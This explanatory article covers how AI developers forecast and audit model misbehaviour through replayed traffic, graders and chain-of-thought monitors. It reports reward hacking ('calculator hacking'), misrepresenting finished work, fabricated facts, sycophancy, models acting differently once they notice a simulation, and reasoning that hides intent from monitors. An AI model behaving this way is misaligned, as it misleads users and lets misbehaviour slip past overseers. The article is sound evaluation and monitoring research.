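A simulator can seem almost perfectly realistic and still give a bad forecast. Suppose a tool refuses access in one task out of 200, and an agent misbehaves only after such a refusal, by looking for a way around it. A simulator that always grants access would produce none of these failures, so the forecast rate of misbehaviour would be zero. If its results in the other 199 tasks were indistinguishable from real ones, a discriminator that always recognised the missing refusal would still be right in only 50.25% of cases.

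A better check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own Codex tasks and compared the results with its real behaviour inside OpenAI. The rates were similar, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging, but a model replaying its own work is an easy case for the simulator. GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of its earlier tool calls, and the original trajectory already contains their results. A new model will probably make more calls whose results the simulator has to generate.

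According to the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had each model and its predecessor continue from the same conversation prefixes, so that different tasks could not explain a difference in their rates of misaligned behaviour. A monitoring model then graded the final turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers such behaviour when it is part of a broader misaligned plan.

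GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, mostly because of minor misbehaviour. Sometimes it treated existing work as its own, or changed things when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4.

The simulation forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This match supports the method more directly than the discriminator test does, because it concerns what the agents did. However, some of the prefixes came from staff using a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI already had examples of the work people would give the new model. A developer with only the old model's traffic would not have such examples.

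OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI had identified Sol's misbehaviour in coding tasks by reading its chain of thought. If it did the same for Astra, some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor no longer caught.

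OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff's tasks are more informative about risks inside the company than about how a model will behave for customers. Its employees give agents different work than customers do, and they often run the models at the highest reasoning efforts. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's persistence at those settings partly explains its increase in severe misbehaviour.

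In December 2026, OpenAI described replaying a fixed set of production conversations as a way to compare successive models on the same work. For agents, it still relied on a tool simulator. It acknowledged that if tool results are inconsistent, the tested model can realise it is in a simulation and behave differently, even when the task came from a real user. For example, a deleted folder might reappear, as in the backup example. Newer models are better at noticing these inconsistencies, so OpenAI expects to have to keep improving the simulator and checking its results against live deployment.

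## Finding failures that nobody thought to test for

A replay can produce hundreds of thousands of new answers, but a grader checks them only for the failures described in its instructions. Written test suites are more limited, because someone must foresee a failure both to write a prompt that might cause it and to tell the grader to look for it.

A record of earlier models' failures helps only if the new model fails in the same ways. During its own training, each model learns to give answers that score well, and it may find a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. This is called reward hacking, and it can leave a model with a habit that no earlier model had.

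### Reading answers without a checklist

Williams and colleagues use an automated audit of the replayed answers to look for new kinds of failure. A larger sample will contain more kinds of failure, but the audit still has to detect them.

Suppose a candidate model sometimes leaves out a difficult clause when translating a contract, without saying so. An auditing model might flag forty such answers and explain what is wrong with each. A single flag could be a fluke or the auditor's mistake, so the next step is to group flags with similar explanations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with conversations from released models. The auditing models explain each problem, quote the evidence and describe the effect on the user, then cluster and summarise the problems to find patterns.

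Someone must then decide whether a cluster shows a real problem and whether that problem is new. In the GPT-5.4 study, this happened in a separate adjudication step, under rules the researchers had set in advance. A type of misbehaviour counted as new only if it fitted none of the existing categories. The missing clauses might not qualify, because OpenAI already tracks cases in which a model falsely claims to have finished a task. An audit that starts with broader categories will report fewer new failures.

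The auditor flagged forty missing clauses but may have overlooked sixty more, so its flags can't serve as a count. OpenAI therefore writes a grader for each new type of failure and runs it on the whole sample. It can then forecast the rate of the new type like any other.

OpenAI searched only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. New kinds of forbidden content were outside the search.

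### Calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues know of one significant new type of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 series. It appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. In an invented example, a user asks whether €900 will cover six nights in a Lisbon hotel. The model uses the browser tool to divide 900 by 6, then answers as if it had looked up hotel prices.

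Ordinary tests could easily miss this. The arithmetic is right and the conclusion about the budget may be too, so the answer might pass an accuracy test. It would also pass a test of whether the model uses its browser for questions about current prices, because the log contains a browser call. To find the fault, an auditor has to compare what the tool did with what the answer implies.

Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as reward hacking, but neither they nor OpenAI's announcement explains what in GPT-5.1's training encouraged it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model used the calculator so that it wouldn't have to cite sources.

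The GPT-5.1 forecast used prefixes from conversations with GPT-5, which did not engage in calculator hacking. A replay can still reveal the behaviour, because the old conversations only need to contain requests that trigger it in the new model. Williams and colleagues say their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release.

However, the analysis was done after GPT-5.1 had already reached users. OpenAI's announcement says in one place that the audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour, and in another that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". The study supports only the first claim. Researchers who test an audit on a past failure may also unintentionally design it in a way that makes that failure easier to find.

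Calculator hacking was also common, which made it easier to find. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour for which it compared forecasts with outcomes. If that comparison covers all the releases in the study, the rate was above the 322 per 100,000 that OpenAI measured for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. A sample of 200,000 answers would then contain more than 640 examples. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence about sensitivity", because it rests on one relatively prevalent behaviour.

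OpenAI added calculator hacking to its list of tracked categories, but later models still did it. The measured rate was 11 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. The simulation had forecast only 1.7 for GPT-5.4, 21 times too low. An error this large could also make the audit miss a new behaviour. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have contained three or four examples, compared with about 70 in the same number of real turns.

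### How rare a failure the audit could find

Before looking at GPT-5.4's behaviour in production, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would reach a rate of about 3 per 100,000 turns. They calculated this threshold from their sample size, so it reflects what they could detect rather than how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

They assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 turns. A type with rate *r* occurs 700,000 × *r* times on average, but the actual number varies by chance. If the average were ten, the sample would contain fewer than ten cases about 46% of the time.

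The researchers wanted a total risk of at most 5% that a new type at or above the threshold would occur too seldom in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types. The chance that at least one of ten things goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, so each type could have a risk of 0.5%. The threshold is the lowest *r* for which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 turns) ≤ 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005.

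The solution is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 will contain about 20 cases on average (700,000 × 0.0000286), and about one sample in 200 will contain fewer than ten.

The limit of ten new types has little effect on the result. Allowing for only one would lower the threshold to about 2.2 per 100,000, and allowing for a hundred would raise it to about 3.4. Sample size matters much more. The 700,000 turns came from GPT-5.4's own traffic after release, while OpenAI had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 for the replay. Twenty expected cases in 200,000 answers is a rate of 10 per 100,000, so a pre-release audit of that size could give the same assurance only for failures at least three times as common.

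The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new type, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a type that occurs ten times or more. If the audit instead flags only half of the cases and needs ten flags to recognise a pattern, a type at the threshold would produce ten flags on average, and the audit would miss it 46% of the time. The type would have to be twice as common for that risk to fall back to 0.5%.

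That example assumes the auditor misses cases at random. If it never recognises a behaviour as wrong, a larger sample won't help. A developer could estimate recall by withholding a known category of failure from the auditor and checking whether the auditor rediscovers it. Williams and colleagues report only one such rediscovery, of calculator hacking.

Even with perfect recall, the threshold allows many failures on a large service. A failure just below the threshold would happen about 2,900 times a day on a service that handles 100 million turns a day.

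### Searching for conversations that went badly

A replay stops before the user can respond, so the auditor has only the answer to judge. After release, auditors can also use the user's reaction. Sheahan asked models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

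In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete individual cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. Sheahan notes that the problem would have been hard to detect without this feedback. A replay would have ended with the macro, so an auditor would have had to notice the ambiguity without the user's report.

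Other problems become visible only over several turns. In one conversation, ChatGPT offered to do the next step instead of doing it, which would have been harmless once, but it ended eight consecutive replies this way until the user told it to stop.

Searching only where violations are twice as common saves effort but can miss most of them. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching only that 10% would cover about 18% of the conversations with violations. Conversation length may also explain part of the difference in violation rates, because longer conversations give the user more time to become annoyed and the model more chances to break a rule.

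The search can also find failures by luck. In another of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT warned a user against asking for money but later polished the user's message asking someone for a gift card. It may have been helping with a romance scam. The search picked out this conversation because the draft message described its sender as distressed, and a model took this as a sign that the user was distressed.

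Sheahan also checked whether the method could find differences between models that OpenAI already knew about. Without being told what to expect, the judging models found that GPT-5's problems involved a less conversational tone more often than GPT-4o's did, and that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. Both findings matched what users and OpenAI had observed.

The results depend on the judging model. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than the older reasoning models o3 and o1 at finding real problems while avoiding false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year before GPT-5, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. A newer model may still find new problems in conversations where an older one found none.

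### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Looking for conversations where the user's mood worsens is a poor way to find failures that users enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

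OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal signals. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

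OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old one, people seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about changes in tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed these impressions and released the update.

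Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, said OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI also said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. But a tester's sense that something is off doesn't show how serious the problem is or how many people it will affect. An open-ended search through many conversations could have helped OpenAI find out what the testers were noticing.

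OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the company's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

Testing on real traffic did not solve this problem either. The people in the A/B test were using ChatGPT normally, so artificial prompts can't explain the good result. OpenAI measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. Since user ratings had also become part of the training reward, the A/B test partly measured something the model had been trained to maximise.

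An audit of replayed answers might have done better, because the behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. But a single flattering answer can pass for a friendly one. An auditor that compared the old and new models' answers to the same prefix would have a better chance of noticing that the new model praised users more and contradicted them less.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch. Sycophancy tests protect against a repeat of this failure. To catch failures it had not foreseen, OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to add a phase, in some cases, in which volunteers would try a model before its release.

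### Newer Claude models in older conversations

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from testing its Claude models on sycophancy and on suicide and self-harm, using both synthetic tests and real conversations. Users had shared the real conversations through Claude's feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, and Anthropic had newer models continue the conversations from the middle.

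OpenAI draws its prefixes at random, but Anthropic chose conversations in which users had described mental health struggles, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the older models had sometimes responded badly. Anthropic says the test measures whether a newer model can recover from such a start, not how likely Claude is to respond well from the beginning. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

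| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn test scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models scored almost the same on single messages. On real conversations, the older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately about a third of the time and Opus 4.5 nine times out of ten. The multi-turn scenarios also ranked the three models in this order, with a gap of 30 percentage points between the two Opus models. Much of what the single-message test missed therefore seems to depend on the length of the conversation, and synthetic conversations can be long too. The real conversations were not harder for every model, since Opus 4.5 scored higher on them than on the scenarios.

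The two kinds of test gave very different impressions of sycophancy. In Anthropic's synthetic test, one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another grades the tested model's replies. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had sycophancy scores 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had already considered very good. When the models continued real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

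Anthropic attributes this to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes so much that users could find it excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was sycophantic in the other 90%.

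Anthropic had tested for sycophancy since 2022, but it could still learn from real conversations where the problem was concentrated. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic classifier flagged Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

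Anthropic chose to address relationships first because they accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those conversations. That is 3% of all guidance conversations, or about a third of the 9% in which Claude was sycophantic. Users also pushed back more often when discussing relationships, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, twice the rate when they did not.

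Anthropic used these patterns to create synthetic training scenarios. In some, the user criticises Claude's first assessment, and in others the user supplies a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas. Anthropic can't say how much of the drop came from the new scenarios, because many other parts of the training also changed.

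## Estimating how often a failure will occur

If a grader finds *K* failures in *N* turns, the estimated rate is *K*/*N*. Another sample of the same size would give a slightly different count. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*), where *p* = *K*/*N*.

For a rare failure, the standard error is close to √*K* ÷ *N*, or about 1/√*K* as a share of the rate, so even a huge sample gives a rough estimate if it contains few failures. In its sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 turns, OpenAI measured 259 cases of misrepresented work per 100,000, or about 1,800 cases, so the standard error is about 2% of the rate. For extremism, Williams and colleagues give a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, or about 32 cases in a sample of that size, so the standard error is about 18% of the rate.

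### Four failures, or none

Four failures in 200,000 turns give a rate of 2 per 100,000, with a standard error of 1. The usual shortcut for a 95% interval, two standard errors either way, gives 0 to 4 per 100,000. This works badly for small counts, which can't fall below zero but can land well above the average. An exact interval runs from the lowest true rate that would produce four or more failures in at least 2.5% of samples to the highest that would produce four or fewer in at least 2.5%. Here that is about 0.5 to 5 per 100,000, so the true rate could lie anywhere in a tenfold range.

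Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. If a candidate model fails eight times where the old model failed four times, the apparent doubling may be due to chance. If both models had the same true failure rate, twelve failures would split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time. A developer who tracks 20 categories should also expect about one of the 95% intervals to miss the true rate.

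With no failures in 200,000 turns, *K*/*N* and the standard error are both zero, but the true failure rate may not be. The probability that a model with a true failure rate *r* has no failures in *N* turns is (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is 5% when *r* is about 3/*N*. A failure with a true rate of 1.5 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in 200,000 turns, and this rate is the usual upper limit when a sample of that size contains no failures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule to 100,000 conversations and gets 3 per 100,000. Failures much rarer than these limits need a different kind of test.

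A count of zero also causes trouble when a tester wants to know by what factor a forecast missed, since nothing can be divided by zero. Williams and colleagues use a smoothed estimate instead:

smoothed rate = (*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1).

This method adds half a failure and half a good answer to the sample. Four failures in 200,000 turns then give an estimate of 2.25 per 100,000, and no failures give 0.25. With no failures, the estimated rate comes entirely from the added half failure. If a later measurement finds 14 failures in 700,000 turns, or 2 per 100,000, the forecast of 0.25 was too low by a factor of about 8. Another common method adds a whole failure and a whole good answer, which would make the forecast too low by a factor of about 4.

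These intervals account only for random sampling error. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, which corresponds to three flagged answers in about 200,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. OpenAI later measured 35.2 per 100,000, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. The intervals also assume that turns are independent. If all four failures came from one user who kept repeating a request, the real uncertainty would be larger.

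### False alarms

When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can distort the estimated failure rate more than chance does. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 answers are failures, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of good answers. It then flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 50 of the 99,990 good answers. The measured rate is 59 per 100,000, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged answers are failures. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise by only 15%.

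| True failures per 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| 20 | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 49 | 1,849 |

The share of failures that a grader catches is its sensitivity, also called recall. The share of good answers that it leaves unflagged is its specificity, here 99.95%. The table follows from

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

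*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. For the invented grader in the table, false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a failure rate of about 500 per 100,000. All 20 rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 were lower, although its graders will have different error rates.

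OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many of the relevant conversations.

### Correcting the reported rate

A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for medical screening tests:

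true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.00059 + 0.9995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1), or 0.0001, the true rate of 10 per 100,000. If sensitivity and specificity add to 1, the grader flags good answers as often as failures and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the sum is close to 1.

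To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a set of answers that the grader has also judged. Sensitivity is calculated from the answers people label as failures, and specificity from the ones they label as good. The labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict first, because it may sway them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a model to check other models' recommendations against product catalogues, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

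When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. Suppose the tester in the example thinks the grader wrongly flags 0.04% of good answers, when the real figure is 0.05%. The corrected rate is then 21 per 100,000, about twice the true rate. With an estimate of 0.06%, it is slightly below zero. An error in the estimated sensitivity matters much less. If the tester thinks sensitivity is 80% when it is really 90%, the corrected rate is 11 per 100,000.

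To reduce the standard error to 5 per 100,000, which is still half the true rate, people would have to label about 250,000 good answers. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, for example ten answers of each kind, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between failures and good answers. That suits graders that are wrong fairly often. Here, the grader would almost certainly raise no false alarms on ten good answers, so the pilot couldn't be used to estimate how rare false alarms are.

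Medical researchers have the same difficulty with much more common conditions. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrected the results of a rapid HIV test in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had tested positive. The test's specificity was estimated in another study from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. In the recommender study, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three hand-labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

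It is usually more practical to have people read the answers that the grader flagged. In a sample of 200,000 turns, the grader in the example would flag about 118, and a reader would find that 18 of them were failures. This share is the grader's precision, and the calculation becomes

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ sensitivity.

But this requires somebody to read users' conversations, which developers may want to avoid for privacy reasons. The experts may also disagree with each other. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate replies to people in distress, the raters reached the same conclusion in only 71% to 77% of cases.

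### Failures that the grader misses

Reading flagged answers doesn't reveal what the grader missed. In the example, two of the 199,882 unflagged answers are missed failures, and a random sample is unlikely to include them. Developers therefore have to collect known failures from elsewhere and count how many the grader catches.

OpenAI did this for the model that monitors its coding agents. Reviewers had labelled 21 real transcripts from inside the company as level 3, OpenAI's second-highest level of severity. The monitor judged each transcript ten times, and across all these runs it gave a rating of level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in 69% of runs.

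Repeating the runs shows whether the monitor is consistent, but there are still only 21 transcripts. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could be missing up to about 13% of such cases. OpenAI's reviewers also mostly read transcripts that a monitor has already rated level 3 or 4. If the 21 were found that way, the test set has too few of the cases that monitors overlook.

The monitor's sensitivity also depends on its instructions. OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's prompt to imitate failures nobody had described yet. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but it rated fewer than half as level 3, so most would have fallen below the level that human reviewers normally read.

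*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a much less sensitive grader, used on agents that carry out transactions for customers. It caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one batch that contained failures it flagged none. No correction can help in that case, because this grader might report a rate of zero whether failures are absent or just hard for it to detect.

### One grader before and after release

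OpenAI uses the same frozen graders before and after release, so a good match between predicted and measured rates shows only that it can forecast the graders' results. Williams and colleagues say their rates come from fixed procedures that "have been validated but may be imperfect".

False alarms can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example, suppose the simulation contains 10 failures per 100,000 turns and live use contains 20. The forecast of the true rate would be too low by a factor of 2. But the grader flags 59 turns per 100,000 before release and 68 after, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.15, because both figures include 50 false alarms.

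The comparison also becomes unreliable if the grader makes different mistakes on different sets of answers. OpenAI's simulated release of GPT-5.5 suggested that the model would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details was causing false alarms in this category and might be affecting the two models differently. It didn't explain how, but a model might replace a deleted name with an invented one and say so in its chain of thought, which a grader could count as fabrication.

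For the same reason, a tester can't measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on one model and use them to correct the next model's rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this assumes the grader makes the same errors on both models. A new model may write longer answers or phrase its claims more carefully, and either could change how often the grader is wrong.

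### Grading with the chain of thought

Some of OpenAI's categories depend on what the model had worked out before it answered. OpenAI defines a fabricated fact as information that the model presents as true even though its chain of thought indicates otherwise. If a user asks when the local library opened and the model replies "1974", the answer may be wrong because the model learned the wrong date. But if the model wrote in its chain of thought that it has no record of the date and that 1974 sounds plausible, it has concealed a guess. The reply is the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs the chain of thought to tell error from deception.

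OpenAI compared monitors across 13 evaluations in 24 test environments and found that those that could read the chain of thought were substantially more informative than those that saw only the model's actions and final output. The evidence from ordinary chat is weaker. In an experiment with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of misaligned behaviour. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.5 when the grader saw the chain of thought and 3.1 when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

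Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with more models and got an average of 4.0 without the chain of thought and 3.6 with it. The average covers categories that need the chain of thought to very different degrees. For concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on how sure the model was, the error grew roughly threefold without it. The grader needs the chain of thought less to catch a false claim about a tool, because it can compare the answer with the record of tool calls.

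A grader that relies on the chain of thought will miss more failures if the text stops showing how the model reached its answer. Williams and colleagues mention three ways this could happen: future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps, or learn to obscure their intent. Suppose two successive models each deceive the user in 100 of every 100,000 turns. The grader can detect the deception from the old model's reasoning in 80 of those cases, but from the new model's in only 40. The reported rate falls by half even though the actual rate hasn't changed. The check after release wouldn't expose the mistake. To notice that the grader was catching fewer failures, a developer would need failures confirmed in another way, for example by comparing claims with tool records.

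### Deception rates for GPT-5

Before OpenAI published its deployment simulations, it was already measuring how often failures occurred in conversations representative of real traffic. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading the chain of thought had flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, its earlier reasoning model, and in about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking.

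From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the rate of deception fell by a little more than half in representative conversations, but about tenfold on one of the synthetic tests in the same document. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks with missing information and broken tools, so its training had included situations like this one.

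On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If both figures held for the traffic, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. But the same monitor's precision will be lower where deception is rarer, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of the dataset was deceptive.

By the Rogan–Gladen formula, if the monitor had 84% recall and no false alarms, the true rates would be 5.7% for o3 and 2.5% for GPT-5 Thinking. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of each model's honest responses, the true rates would be 4.6% and 1.3%. The improvement would then be larger than OpenAI reported, because false alarms would make up nearly half of GPT-5 Thinking's flags.

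One category of deception, in which the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required them, became more common with GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI noted that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite. Whether to count those cases depends on how deception is defined, so no statistical correction can settle it.

The 2.1% rate is far above those in OpenAI's later study, where GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour occurred in 0.32% of turns. The difference doesn't show a sevenfold improvement, because the earlier monitor counted all kinds of deception together, including minor ones, while the later study used a separate grader for each kind.

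### Turns, conversations or users

The same failures can give very different rates depending on whether the developer divides by turns, conversations or users. A service might have a million users a week, each of whom has eight conversations of five turns. If the model fails in 10 of every 100,000 turns, it fails in 4,000 of that week's 40 million turns.

| Who experiences the failures | Per 100,000 turns | Share of conversations | Share of users |
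|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 users, once each | 10 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 200 users, 20 times each, in four conversations | 10 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The rate per turn is a sensible measure for dangerous instructions, because a single answer can do the harm. It is less suitable for emotional reliance, because twenty replies that encourage one person's dependence may do more damage than one such reply to each of twenty people. A developer would want to know how many users receive such replies and how often each user receives them.

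In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates, per user and per message, of how often what users wrote showed signs of distress. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Rates per user also depend on the period measured. If the number of active users stays the same, the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania over four weeks would be 0.07% if the same people showed them every week, but could reach 0.28% if different people did each week.

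Deployment simulation can only produce a failure rate per turn, because the tester sees one new reply in each conversation and can't tell whether two failures happened to the same person unless conversations are linked to accounts.

A failure rate per turn can fall even when users are no better off. Suppose a model falsely reports one task in every 1,000 as finished, and each task takes one turn. The rate is 100 false reports per 100,000 turns. If the model's successor makes just as many false reports but asks for a needless confirmation before every task, each task takes two turns and the rate falls to 50 per 100,000 turns.

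## Comparing the forecast with what happened after release

OpenAI tested deployment simulation most thoroughly with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 turns of live traffic from 7 to 21 days after release. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after both models had been released.

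### Two cheaper ways to forecast

A close forecast is worth little if a cheaper method would have come just as close, so the researchers compared simulation with two baselines.

The previous-rate baseline uses the rate measured for the preceding model as the forecast for the new one. GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 56 of every 100,000 turns, so the baseline forecast for GPT-5.4 is also 56 per 100,000. The baseline needs only measurements the developer already has, but it can never predict a change.

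The other baseline uses challenging prompts. To convert scores on these prompts into rates for live use, the researchers took the three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), each with a failure rate *x* on the challenging prompts and a rate *q* in live use. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log *q* = *a* × log *x* + *b*.

This equation forecasts GPT-5.4's failure rate in live use from its failure rate on the challenging prompts. OpenAI has suitable prompts for only nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are kinds of forbidden content.

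A line fitted to only three points can be far off when the new score lies outside the range of the old ones. On prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of the time, but GPT-5.4 didn't fail at all. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the smoothed estimate, which adds half a failure. The resulting forecast was 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but OpenAI measured 11.4.

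### Three versions of the comparison

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans. They say they did this on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. But the measurement period began on 12 March, seven days after release, which puts the release on 5 March, the day before the registration. A difference in time zones may explain this.

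After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The categories, the measurement period and the tests stayed the same. Nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until 21 April, but GPT-5.4 had been in public use for about six weeks when they registered the new forecasts, so they may have had a general idea of how it behaved. OpenAI's June announcement describes the forecasts as pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision.

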